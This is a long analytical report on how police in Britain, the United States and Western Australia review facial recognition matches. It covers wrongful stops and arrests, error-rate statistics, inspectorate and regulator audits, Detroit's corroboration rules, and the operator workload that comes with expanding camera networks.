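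One of the three people wrongly stopped was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him about 20 metres from the van and led him by the wrists into a side street, where he was visibly distressed. Staff in the van later rejected the match.

A second reviewer who adds stops but never cancels any can only increase the number of innocent people stopped, however good that reviewer is at comparing faces. Two checks protect people better than one only if each reviewer can prevent a stop alone.

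### Suspicion that starts with the software

In ordinary street policing, an officer becomes suspicious after recognising someone or noticing something odd. Fussey and colleagues argue that with an alert, the software does the recognising first, and the officer then interprets its suggestion without having already formed a suspicion of their own. In their account, officers become intermediaries and the technology has a "framing and priming role".

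The article combines the London observations with a separate study of trials by South Wales Police in 2017 and 2018. South Wales trainers told operators to ignore similarity scores and look at the faces, but the scores still seemed to influence the operators, who often read high ones aloud. In several London cases, a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. Some officers also considered the offence listed on the watchlist, which has no bearing on whether two faces match.

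Yet South Wales officers who had been primed in this way still rejected most alerts. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where many of the watchlist photographs were poor, the system produced 2,632 alerts and officers accepted 78, or 3%. Across the other South Wales deployments in the study they accepted 80 of 268, about 30%, compared with 62% in London. Both forces used algorithms from NEC, at similar thresholds. Unlike South Wales officers, London officers always settled a disagreement by attempting a stop.

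One likely reason for the difference is that South Wales officers saw so many wrong alerts. Fussey and colleagues describe an operator who grew frustrated with a run of them and came to trust the system less. In London some deployments went for hours without an alert, and the researchers suggest that boredom may have made officers readier to act when one finally came. An officer working with an accurate modern system would have neither the South Wales operator's reason for distrust nor much practice at rejecting matches. (The acceptance rates don't show whether South Wales officers rejected the right alerts, and some of the people they dismissed may have been on the watchlist.)

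### When an alert justifies a stop

Police in England and Wales can approach anyone and ask questions. To make someone stay, or to arrest them without a warrant, officers generally need reasonable suspicion. The officer must actually suspect the person of involvement in an offence and have facts or information that would lead a reasonable outsider to suspect it too. A hunch is not enough, but the officer doesn't need proof.

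Yeung and Li (2025), in *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'*, compared police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice. They argue that because the software can be wrong, an alert alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* quotes their conclusion that a match alone does not legally oblige someone to cooperate when officers first try to question them.

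Practice in the London trials was less clear. Officers had a script for telling people about the alert, which included the words "we are requesting your name". Most people proved who they were with an identity document, and if they didn't offer one, officers could use a mobile fingerprint scanner. If people refused to give fingerprints, as happened at Romford, officers could arrest them and take them to a police station. These requests were hard to treat as voluntary because refusing could lead to arrest, especially for people who didn't know the law.

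Police could reply that a match from a very accurate system is better evidence of identity than a witness's description, which officers often act on. That is a good answer for someone wanted on a warrant, where the main question is whether officers have found the right person. It is weaker for the rest of the watchlist, which can include people not suspected of anything new. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes officers in Victoria briefly questioning a man after an alert and letting him go. The police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. Even a correct match would have shown only that he was under restrictions, and the officers would have needed other grounds to suspect he had broken them.

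### The stop of Shaun Thompson

Shaun Thompson campaigns against knife crime. In February 2024 (Computer Weekly says a year later), he was on his way home from a volunteer shift in Croydon with Street Fathers, a youth outreach group, when the Met's system wrongly matched him to someone on a watchlist. Officers stopped him and could then compare the watchlist photograph with him in person as well as with the camera image.

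Thompson showed the officers several identity documents indicating that he was not the person on the watchlist. The officers still repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. They held him for almost 30 minutes.

Questions and documents are supposed to make the street check better than the on-screen check, but they didn't end this stop. Computer Weekly gives no explanation from the officers. The officers may have suspected that the documents were false or borrowed, in which case a fingerprint would have been more convincing. But in the earlier trials, officers had turned to fingerprints when people offered no document, and Thompson had offered several. Thompson said he felt "guilty until proven innocent", and the officers do seem to have given the alert more weight than the evidence against it, which left him to disprove the match.

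If the alert was the officers' only reason to suspect Thompson, each document he showed them weakened their grounds and made the threat of arrest harder to justify. He and civil liberties campaigners challenged the Met's use of the technology in court and lost in April 2026.

### Are false alerts now rare?

After the ruling, the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, defended the system with figures for 2025. According to The Record, he said that the cameras captured more than 3 million faces and triggered only 12 false alerts, and that nobody the system misidentified was arrested. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, counts 231 deployments that year, 1,130 arrests, and 925 people whom officers stopped without taking further action. Zoë Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology.

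The number of false alerts is more informative as a share of all alerts than as a share of faces scanned. Twelve false alerts in 3 million faces is one in 250,000, but almost any system looks good by that measure, because few people in a crowd are on the watchlist. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022) gives the example of a system that scans 10,000 people and produces ten matches, seven of them wrong. Those seven are 0.07% of the people scanned but 70% of the matches.

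Even on that comparison, the Met is probably right that false alerts have become rare. Garbett's figures for arrests and stops without further action add up to 2,055, so 12 false alerts would be about 0.6% of them. In the 2018 and 2019 deployments, 64% of stops were of the wrong person.

The higher threshold and newer algorithms probably explain most of the improvement, rather than better checking by officers. Fussey and Murray list the scores for the 37 usable alerts at Soho and Romford. Only three reached 0.64, the Met's current threshold, and all three were correct. The current threshold would therefore have prevented every wrong stop at those four deployments without any help from officers, but it would also have missed five of the eight people whom the police correctly identified. The software has changed since then, so those scores may not be quite comparable with today's.

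If only 12 alerts were false, the software had correctly identified nearly all of the 925 people whom officers stopped and let go. Some of these stops may have been useful, for example to check that someone was obeying a court order. Others may have resembled the one at Romford, where the police records were out of date. A count of false alerts includes only mistaken matches, so it leaves out people stopped for no good reason because of an error in the watchlist, who have the same complaint as people the software misidentified.

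According to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*, Greater Manchester Police's cameras produced 34 alerts at Manchester's two-day Caribbean Carnival in August 2026, and officers made 11 arrests. The other alerts included ones for registered sex offenders, whose conditions officers checked, for several people allegedly known to carry knives, and for a missing child. The force says it misidentified nobody at the carnival and only one person, a woman at the Manchester Marathon, in more than a million scans.

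The few remaining errors may fall disproportionately on Black people. Big Brother Watch's *Stop Facial Recognition* reports that 80% of the people misidentified in London in 2025 were Black, though that figure rests on only about ten people. The Met also tends to deploy the cameras in areas with more Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity residents than the London average, according to Garbett. To separate the effect of the software from that of location, researchers would need to know how many Black people walked past the cameras.

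### What the totals leave out

Neither Rowley's figures nor Garbett's include the override rate, so they can't show how much officer review contributed. If the 12 false alerts are all the wrong alerts the software produced, there was about one for every 19 deployments, and officers had almost no errors to catch. If the 12 are only the errors police confirmed by speaking to someone, officers may have dismissed many more at the screen and spared those people a stop.

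The Manchester carnival results have the same problem. If all 34 alerts were correct, an officer who accepted every one without looking would have had a perfect record. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited the force's live system and rated its compliance "reasonable". Biometric Update reports that the audit drew on policies, interviews, records and demonstrations of the technology. These would not show how often officers accept wrong matches unless the auditors had inserted some as a test.

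In 2021, Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens called for monitoring of how often, and in which circumstances, officers reach a different decision from the software. Computer Weekly quotes this from their evidence to a House of Lords committee.

Some stops near the cameras involve no alert. At Romford in January 2019, police made eight arrests, only two of which came from alerts. Officers noticed one man because he covered his face with his hood, and an officer's phone then matched him to the watchlist. Officers chased and searched two people who ran down a side street after passing the information boards, then arrested them for drug offences. Another man received a £90 public order fine after a confrontation that began when he avoided the camera. An officer photographed him and found no match. Counting alerts doesn't measure how often the cameras lead to stops like these, however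 accurate the alerts are.

The claim that mistaken stops end in short conversations is even harder to test. The man in Victoria spoke to officers only briefly, and many other wrongly identified people may have done the same. But the mayor of London told Garbett that police have no duty to make a record when they stop and speak to someone for any reason, including facial recognition. Without records, nobody can work out how long mistaken stops usually last, what documents people showed or whether officers demanded fingerprints. A half-hour stop like Thompson's would appear in Rowley's totals only as one false alert and no arrest.

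## What investigators do with matches from image searches

Shaun Thompson's documents were evidence that the cameras had flagged the wrong man, because the police were looking for someone with a different name. Such documents don't help a person whom police have named through an image search, because the police start with a picture of an unknown offender, use the software to find a name, and arrest the person with that name. Officers could confirm that Alvi Choudhury was the man whose name the software had returned without learning that he had nothing to do with the burglary.

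An operator who accepts a match passes it to an investigator, who decides whether to look for other evidence, show photographs to a witness or make an arrest. Investigators may have days to find a mistake, but the operator may not tell them how doubtful the match was.

### Searching for someone who isn't in the database

Police running an image search don't know who the offender is, whereas they put a face on a live watchlist because they already know whom they want. An offender whom police have never arrested probably won't be in the database. If the offender is missing, software that always returns a fixed number of faces will fill the list with lookalikes. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records. Searches of that database return only faces above a similarity threshold, so some return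 nothing.

Testers measure false matches with the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return somebody. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* quotes the National Physical Laboratory's results for the national database at a lower setting. The rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women it was 9.9%.

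The table applies those rates to 1,000 searches in each group. For illustration, it assumes that 100 of the 1,000 offenders are in the database and that the software finds 90 of them, whatever their ethnicity.

| Person in the image | Searches that find the right person | Searches that return only wrong people | Share of results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90 | fewer than 1 | 0.4% |
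| Asian | 90 | 36 | 29% |
| Black | 90 | 50 | 35% |
| Black woman | 90 | 89 | 50% |

If 500 of the 1,000 offenders were in the database, the share of wrong results for Black people would fall from 35% to about 6%, but the operator would see the same kind of screen in both cases.

These are the results before anyone has reviewed them. If operators did as well as the volunteers who judged the hardest pairs in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, they would pass on about ten of the 50 wrong results for Black suspects and about 60 of the 90 right ones. About one lead in seven would then name an innocent person. Real rates will depend on the images and the setting.

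The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that almost 98% of searches produced no match or intelligence lead. Offenders may well be missing from the database quite often, but the images might also have been poor, or operators might have rejected nearly everything the software offered. Only the last would be a sign of careful review.

After the laboratory reported the bias in 2024, police leaders raised the national database's threshold, which sent operators fewer wrong matches but also fewer correct ones. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024. Later that month, it lowered the threshold again in response to feedback from police. Lowering it may have been reasonable if operators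 and investigators could be relied on to catch the extra errors, but nobody had measured whether they did.

A second search adds to the risk. Met staff told the data protection regulator that they search the national database only when the force's own system, Reveal, finds no match. This makes sense if another force has arrested the offender. But a failed first search also makes it more likely that the offender is in neither database, and the second search gives the software millions more faces that could include a lookalike. A match from the second search therefore deserves more suspicion than the same match from the first.

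### When a witness picks the same face

In a photo line-up, a detective shows a witness a picture of the suspect among pictures of other people. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that if the witness picks the suspect, this may not give the police a second piece of evidence, because the software's top match determined whose face the witness would see.

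Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If detectives suspect an innocent man because his car was near the shop, he has no special resemblance to the thief, and the witness might pick him 10% of the time. The witness is six times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, so being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by six. Suppose instead that detectives suspect the man because software found his face among millions. Even if he is innocent, he looks like the thief, and the witness might pick him 50% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.2.

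A witness who remembers the thief's face well may be more likely to choose an innocent lookalike over the other people in the line-up, who were probably not picked for looking like the thief in the video. The witness may also be sincere and confident, which will impress a judge who doesn't know how the suspect's photograph got into the line-up.

An operator who compares the same two photographs has much the same problem. The operator can reject a bad match, but agreeing with a match adds no independent evidence. Eurasia Review proposes asking what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the offence if the suggested name disappeared from the case file. Investigators use leads to find evidence, so this test must still count what police find because of a match, such as stolen goods in the suspect's house. A witness's choice from a line-up would count for very little, because it depends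 on the same resemblance.

Some facts that seem to corroborate a match are also weak evidence. A previous conviction adds little evidence when investigators found the suspect in a database of custody photographs, where convictions are common. Living in the same city as the victim isn't much stronger evidence, because many other people live there too.

### Three wrongful arrests

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 on suspicion of robbery and carjacking, after facial recognition misidentified her. She was eight months pregnant, and they held her in a cell for 11 hours. The person who checked the search results could have rejected the match. The detective who followed the lead could have found out that Woodruff was pregnant and compared that with the victim's description and any video of the robber. A supervisor could have asked what other evidence there was. The officers who arrested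 her could see that she was pregnant, and they could have raised it with the detective before taking her away. Anyone who reviewed her detention could also have raised it.

In 2021, officers in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams on a warrant from Maryland, where investigators suspected her of bank fraud because of a false facial recognition match. Her lawyers say that she had never visited Maryland and that she spent six months in jail before the case was dismissed. The people who accepted the match had the first chance to prevent the arrest. The investigators who sought the warrant could then have looked for evidence that she had been in Maryland, and whoever approved the warrant could have required such evidence.

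By the time the warrant reached Oklahoma, the arresting officers needed to establish only whether this was the Kimberlee Williams it named. She was, so a careful identity check would have made them more confident about arresting an innocent woman. They could have reported her denial to Maryland, but they had little reason to distrust a warrant that looked valid. Eurasia Review notes that copying a weak identification between agencies doesn't make it stronger. Each agency may assume that the one before it did the checking. Prosecutors and the court had the last chance to correct the mistake, and they had six months to find out where she had been.

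Thames Valley Police's software matched Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old who lives in Southampton, to CCTV footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Police arrested him at home and, according to Big Brother Watch, held him for nine hours. Choudhury says he has never visited Milton Keynes, and the New Statesman reports that the footage showed a different man of South Asian heritage.

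Whoever checked the match could have rejected it or asked a specialist. Mike Neville, a former detective who founded the Met's super-recogniser unit, told the New Statesman that Thames Valley had about 40 trained super-recognisers and consulted none of them. Neville trains super-recognisers, so he has an interest in forces using them more, but his complaint is fair if his facts are right. Super-recognisers accept far fewer false matches than typical people do, so the force apparently had better reviewers than most available.

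The investigator could also have looked for a link between Choudhury and Milton Keynes before sending anyone to his home. The distance was a reason to check first, though it didn't prove him innocent, since burglars travel. The arresting officers then had a chance to compare him in person with the footage. If they arrested him on suspicion, as English police usually do, no judge had looked at the evidence beforehand. The custody staff could have questioned the grounds for holding him, which should have included more than a resemblance.

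In each case, the most useful evidence against the match came from something other than facial features. The same was true in New York, where police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident. He told CBS New York that he was 6ft 2in and that police were looking for a man of 5ft 6in. Height is easy to check, and checking it takes no skill at comparing faces. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* reports that he spent two days in custody. His lawyer says that the prosecution continued after the defence presented evidence that he was nowhere near the scene.

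### Why 14 known cases are not an error rate

In April 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described Kimberlee Williams as the 14th publicly known person in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after relying on a false facial recognition result. Fourteen known cases is a small number for a country that size. Supporters of the technology could reasonably point out that police also arrest innocent people because of mistaken witnesses, and that image searches sometimes lead police to a guilty person they would not otherwise have found.

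But an error rate needs a denominator, such as the number of arrests that followed a match. Fourteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,400 such arrests, but 0.01% of 140,000. The ACLU's figure is also a minimum, because it counts only cases that have become public. A person may never learn that facial recognition led police to them, especially if the file mentions only a witness who picked them out.

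Figures from New York give some idea of how many cases a national count could miss. The Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants there, says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, half the national total. The two groups may define a case differently, and some cases may be on both lists, but it would be odd if New York had half the country's errors.

Known cases probably also overrepresent people who could easily show that the police were wrong, because they had good evidence of where they were or plainly didn't fit the description. An innocent person who lives near the scene, spent the evening alone and is the right height will find this much harder. That person might plead guilty to get out of jail sooner, and the police would then record the match as a success. Known cases can show how checks fail, but they probably make errors look easier to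 spot than they usually are.

Britain has no reliable rate either. Big Brother Watch mentions a second wrongful arrest, of a roofer in Harlesden who ended up in court. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, could not say for certain whether bias in the national algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests. There may have been none, or forces may not have kept the records needed to find them.

### What inspectors and auditors found

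HMICFRS visited seven police forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 to examine retrospective searches. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls the technology a valuable tool that has reduced the need for public appeals to identify people. But the inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it.

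LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors' finding that experienced investigators generally understood the need for corroboration, while less experienced ones often understood it less well. Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators are also more likely to request searches, so those who request the most searches seem to be those who most need reminding that a match requires corroboration.

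A match does not meet the legal requirements for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure when asked whether it does. A Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database found that nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. The survey reached only 13% of eligible users, and those who answered may differ from those who didn't. Even so, respondents had access to the database, and an ordinary detective who receives their results may well know less.

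In response to the inspection, Big Brother Watch accused officers of treating matches as "bona fide evidence". The inspectors themselves found only a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and acted inappropriately as a result. But they visited just seven forces, and Thames Valley, the force that matched Choudhury, was not one of them. With more than 300,000 searches a year across the country, even a small proportion of such cases could affect many people.

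Two forces made more than 25,000 search requests each in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. Forces often couldn't say how well they used the searches or how much the searches helped solve crimes. A force that doesn't know how many matches led to charges is unlikely to know how many were wrong. HMICFRS wants national requirements for this information by the end of 2027.

National rules already require forces to audit 1% of their searches. Figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council show that two forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the national database, and 22 sent in an incomplete return or none. The total is 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales, so only 12 of them could show that they had audited enough searches.

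Even full compliance might uncover few wrongful arrests. If one search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about 30 a year, and a random sample of 1% of searches would have about a three in four chance of missing them all. Auditors would probably find more by starting with arrests that ended without a charge and checking whether a match had prompted them.

Inspectors also found that searches still included custody images that forces should have deleted. An operator can judge whether a face on the candidate list resembles the suspect, but can't tell from the face that the photograph should have been deleted. Each extra image makes it more likely that a search will return someone who only looks like the suspect, and that person may have had every right to expect that police would no longer include them in searches.

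In 2025 the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that it recommended every force compare any images with the available databases before closing an investigation. There is a good reason for this, since a victim shouldn't lose the chance of justice because nobody ran a quick search. But when police are about to close a case, they usually have little other evidence, so a match found at that point will often have nothing to corroborate it. The two recommendations are compatible only if forces also give investigators time to look for corroboration in cases they had been about to drop.

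The data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), began a series of audits with South Wales and Gwent police. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes later audits at Essex and Leicestershire, where it looked at retrospective searches. The regulator found both good practice and weaknesses. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* describes the ICO's August 2026 report as a "mixed picture" of compliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* says the audits covered five forces and compliance was better for live systems than for retrospective searches.

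The ICO's November 2026 audit of the Met found the same difference. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports 11 recommendations on the live system and 18 on retrospective searches. The ICO marked three of the 18 as urgent and another 11 as high priority, but marked none of those on the live system as urgent. It said the Met's data protection officer appeared "detached from the oversight and management" of retrospective searches. It also could not confirm that investigators were following the rules on how long to keep the images they search with, and found that the Met had poorly documented its practice of searching the national database second.

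The ICO still rated both systems "reasonable" overall. Like the rating in its Manchester audit, this doesn't measure how often reviewers accept wrong matches. The findings suggest that forces pay less attention to the older, less visible technology. Live cameras attract protesters and journalists, who can watch what officers do. A wrong match made at a desk usually comes to light only if police arrest someone and that person learns what prompted the arrest.

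### Fewer searches in Detroit

Detroit has changed how detectives use matches more than most police departments have. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the department's first policy, adopted in 2019, allowed searches only for suspected violent crimes and home invasions, and treated a match as a lead that could not be the sole basis for an arrest. If that last rule was already in force in 2023, as the article suggests, it didn't prevent Woodruff's arrest.

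A detective can satisfy a rule against arresting someone on a match alone by putting the matched face in a line-up, if a witness picks it. The city agreed to close this gap in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match. Under the settlement, detectives may not base a line-up only on a facial recognition lead, or seek an arrest warrant based only on a lead and the resulting line-up choice. They must document independent, reliable evidence and have a supervisor review it.

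This is much better than telling officers to be careful, because it gives the supervisor something definite to look for. Even a supervisor who is bad at matching faces can see that a file contains no other evidence. The weak point is the word "reliable", since a detective under pressure could present a shared neighbourhood or an old conviction as independent evidence.

Detroit police ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The settlement probably explains much of the drop after 2023, but searches had started to fall before it, and Woodruff's arrest and lawsuit may also have made detectives wary.

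Some of this looks like safer use. At least eight of the nine searches in 2025 concerned murders, aggravated assaults or robberies, the crimes for which the public might most readily accept the risk. Only one search produced a lead. Operators may have become stricter about what they accepted, or the offenders may not have been in the database, but nine searches are too few to tell. All nine requests concerned Black men, so any remaining errors will affect the same group as before.

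The rest looks more like abandonment. The department spent about $2.4 million on facial recognition between 2017 and 2022 and has spent nothing since. Victoria Camille, a member of the civilian board that oversees the police, welcomed the low numbers and said the technology should be a "last resort". A detective who must find independent evidence anyway may decide that a search isn't worth the paperwork. Skipping searches prevents wrongful arrests, but it also loses any correct leads they would have produced.

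A year without another known wrongful arrest would not show that the new rules make each search safer. In 2023 there was one known wrongful arrest from 100 searches. At that rate, nine searches would have a 91% chance of producing none, even if detectives worked as they had before the settlement. To show an improvement, Detroit would need to run more searches under the new rules or find old cases that the rules would have stopped.

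The count could also miss searches run on another agency's system. Michigan State Police let other agencies use theirs, and Detroit has an agreement to do so, which is one reason it no longer needs to buy its own. The nine searches may include those run on the state system, but a city that wants to control the technology has to count every search its detectives request, whoever runs it. New York police policy generally bans comparisons with photographs from outside the department unless a senior officer approves them. The Legal Aid Society's *NYPD POST Act Violations* (2025) alleges that police made such comparisons despite the limits.

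On the evidence so far, Detroit has mostly stopped using facial recognition. Its rules on line-ups and warrants may still be worth copying, because they directly address how a match can turn into apparent corroboration. It is unclear whether they would work in a department that runs thousands of searches, since each lead would need a detective with time to investigate it and a supervisor with time to read the file.

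## What happens to review as cameras and alerts multiply

Detroit police ran nine searches in 2025, few enough for a supervisor to read every file. At the Metropolitan Police, the number of alerts is much larger and rising. Its live cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 203 deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, according to Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. The entries in the force's public register, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), add up to about 2,370 alerts in 240 deployments for the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 170 alerts to almost 300.

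Each deployment still produces about ten alerts, and errors are about as rare as before. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives ten false alerts for the earlier year, or about one in 210 alerts. The register lists 13 up to the end of August 2026, or about one in 180. Officers have more alerts to check because the Met deploys the cameras more often, and false alerts have increased along with correct ones.

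Other forces are expanding too. In *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*, Wilding and Boffey counted nearly 4.7 million faces that police scanned in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. They also obtained a Met funding document predicting that fixed cameras could become commonplace in city centres and transport hubs.

### From vans to lamp posts

Until autumn 2025, the Met ran live facial recognition from vans that carried both the cameras and the computers. In October it attached 15 cameras to lamp posts and other street furniture at the two ends of Croydon's high street. Biometric Update's *Bedroq wins £263K contract for Met Police fixed facial recognition cameras* reports that the original plan was for 60. Bedroq, the supplier, says vans worked but "limited scalability and created operational overheads", since each needs officers to staff it.

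With the new cameras, officers watch the feeds remotely while colleagues on the high street respond to alerts. The pilot ran until March 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports 24 operations, more than 470,000 people walking past, 173 arrests and one false alert, which led to a brief conversation. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, but this comparison can't separate the cameras' effect from that of other changes.

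At the halfway point, the Met said it had no plans for permanent cameras anywhere else, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. By June its plans had changed. In *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026), the Metropolitan Police promised lamp-post cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of the year and a faster rollout across London from 2027. The force will be able to move these cameras as crime patterns change. LBC's *Thousands of Oxford Street Christmas shoppers could have faces scanned* (2026) said the Oxford Street cameras were expected in December. The street has about half a million visitors a day.

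The Met says it switches the cameras on only when officers are present on the ground. With a van, this rule adds little, because somebody has to drive it there. Bedroq's system has a web interface that controls the power to each camera remotely, so officers are there because the Met chooses to send them.

### How many alerts there are to check

At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests took about 101 hours of scanning, with roughly 4,650 faces scanned an hour. The Met's announcement doesn't give the number of alerts, but the register does. Its 12 entries for North End, Croydon, between January and March 2026 record 161 alerts in 50 hours and 39 minutes, or 3.2 an hour.

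The register doesn't show which deployments used lamp-post cameras, but those at North End after 16 January almost certainly did. It lists 70 arrests from them, and the Met's total for the pilot also rose by 70, from 103 at the halfway point to 173 at the end.

Alerts were rarer in Western Australia, where police deployed a marked van 100 times across 43 locations between June and October 2026. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reports 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and 122 arrests. That is one alert for every 4,700 faces, compared with one for every 1,600 in Croydon. At the Australian rate, Croydon's cameras would have averaged about one alert an hour.

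Nine of the 292 alerts were wrong. The force reports this as 0.00065% of faces scanned, but it is 3.1% of alerts, about six times the Met's rate. Eurasia Review gave interim figures of eight errors in the first 209 alerts, which leaves one in the last 83. With numbers this small, the improvement could be chance.

Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) quotes another objection from Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, who argues that the true error rate will be known only when courts have dealt with the 122 people arrested. If half are not convicted, he says, the rate will be 50%. But a court can acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly, so convictions measure the strength of the police's case rather than the accuracy of the match.

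### How many errors the screen check caught

The Western Australian force says that officers check every alert before acting on it, considering how similar the images are, the similarity score and the conditions. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that each of the nine incorrect alerts ended in a conversation with the person, which he meant as reassurance because nobody was arrested. But if those nine were all the errors, the check at the screen missed every one, and officers discovered them only by talking to people in the street.

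Results in London were somewhat better in the year to September 2025. BBC News reported that the system wrongly flagged ten people, and that officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

The Met's 2026 register partly supplies the override rate that was missing from Mark Rowley's totals. It classes alerts as true or false, and as confirmed or unconfirmed. An alert that an operator dismissed at the screen, without anyone speaking to the person, should appear as an unconfirmed false alert. Every entry up to the end of August lists zero unconfirmed false alerts.

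Either operators hardly ever reject an alert, or the Met records rejections somewhere else or not at all. The four people whom officers didn't stop the year before suggest that the Met may count an alert as confirmed when an operator is sure enough from the images. But if the column means what it seems to mean, officers tried to follow up almost all of about 2,370 alerts, much as they would have done with no operator, and they would have been right more than 99% of the time.

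### How many sites one operator could watch

An operator at a single site in Croydon has very little to do. If judging an alert takes a minute, 3.2 alerts an hour leave almost 57 minutes with nothing to judge. A manager who sees this will probably give the operator more sites, and remote feeds make that easy. The share of time the operator spends judging alerts is

workload = (sites × alerts per site per hour × minutes per alert) ÷ operator minutes available per hour

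If alerts arrive at the Croydon rate, each takes one minute, and the operator is available throughout each hour, the workload reaches 50% at about nine sites. The one-minute figure is a guess, and the table shows how much the result changes with it and with the alert rate. The row with 7.3 alerts an hour uses the rate from Croydon's busiest deployment in the register, on 16 April, when the cameras produced 18 alerts in under two and a half hours.

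| Alerts per site per hour | Time per alert | Sites if the operator is busy half the time | Sites if one alert in ten has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (Western Australian rate) | 1 minute | 30 | 6 |
| 3.2 (Croydon average) | 20 seconds | 28 | 6 |
| 3.2 (Croydon average) | 1 minute | 9 | 2 |
| 3.2 (Croydon average) | 2 minutes | 5 | 1 |
| 7.3 (Croydon's busiest) | 1 minute | 4 | 1 |

If alerts arrive at random, even an operator who is busy only half the time will keep half of them waiting, because the chance that a new alert arrives while the operator is judging another equals the share of time the operator is busy. Those alerts wait about a minute on average and then take another minute to judge. By then, a passer-by walking at 80 metres a minute would be 160 metres away.

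An operator with a queue can work faster, but in experiments people in a hurry relied more on the algorithm's answer. The operator can also send the description to the street before deciding, as some of the Met's control-room officers did in the 2018 and 2019 trials. Neither would appear in the records as a delay. The last column is therefore a safer guide than the column before it, and on Croydon's figures it gives about two sites per operator.

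A larger control room would cope better, because alerts from a surge at one site can go to whichever operators are free. Four operators sharing 36 sites would each be as busy as one operator with nine, but only about one alert in seven would have to wait. A force could also staff that room with its best face matchers. The Met has far too few super-recognisers to put one in every van, but a handful could judge every alert in London.

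### How often an operator meets an error

At the Met's current error rate, an operator who watched only Croydon would see a wrong alert about once in 14 deployments. An operator who watched nine such sites would see one about every six hours. Only one in 180 alerts would still be wrong, so the low-prevalence effect would probably make operators more likely to miss them. But the operator would get some practice, and a supervisor could give useful feedback.

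Small forces have the opposite problem, because their operators see very few alerts. Surrey Police's *Surrey register of deployments* (2026) shows five alerts in total from spring deployments in Epsom, Woking and Guildford, and one of those deployments produced none. At that rate of alerts and London's error rate, Surrey's operators would see their first wrong alert after about 110 deployments. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* describes Suffolk officers working with a van on loan from Bedfordshire. They ran three operations in August and planned three more for November. As the technology spreads to forces like these, more of the people judging alerts will never have seen the system make a mistake.

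### The street team runs short first

Judging an alert may take a minute, but acting on it takes much longer. Croydon's cameras led to about 1.7 arrests an hour. If each arrest occupies two officers for two hours, including the journey to custody, and every other alert occupies two officers for ten minutes, one site keeps between seven and eight officers busy. An operator spends only about three minutes an hour judging that site's alerts. If another team collects the prisoners and the arresting officers return within half an hour, the site still needs two or three officers.

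One operator could watch nine sites, but those sites would need between 20 and 67 officers on the street. These numbers are rough, but under any plausible assumptions the sites would need more officers on the street than operators at screens. A force that adds cameras without adding officers will run out of people to make stops long before it runs out of people to watch the screens.

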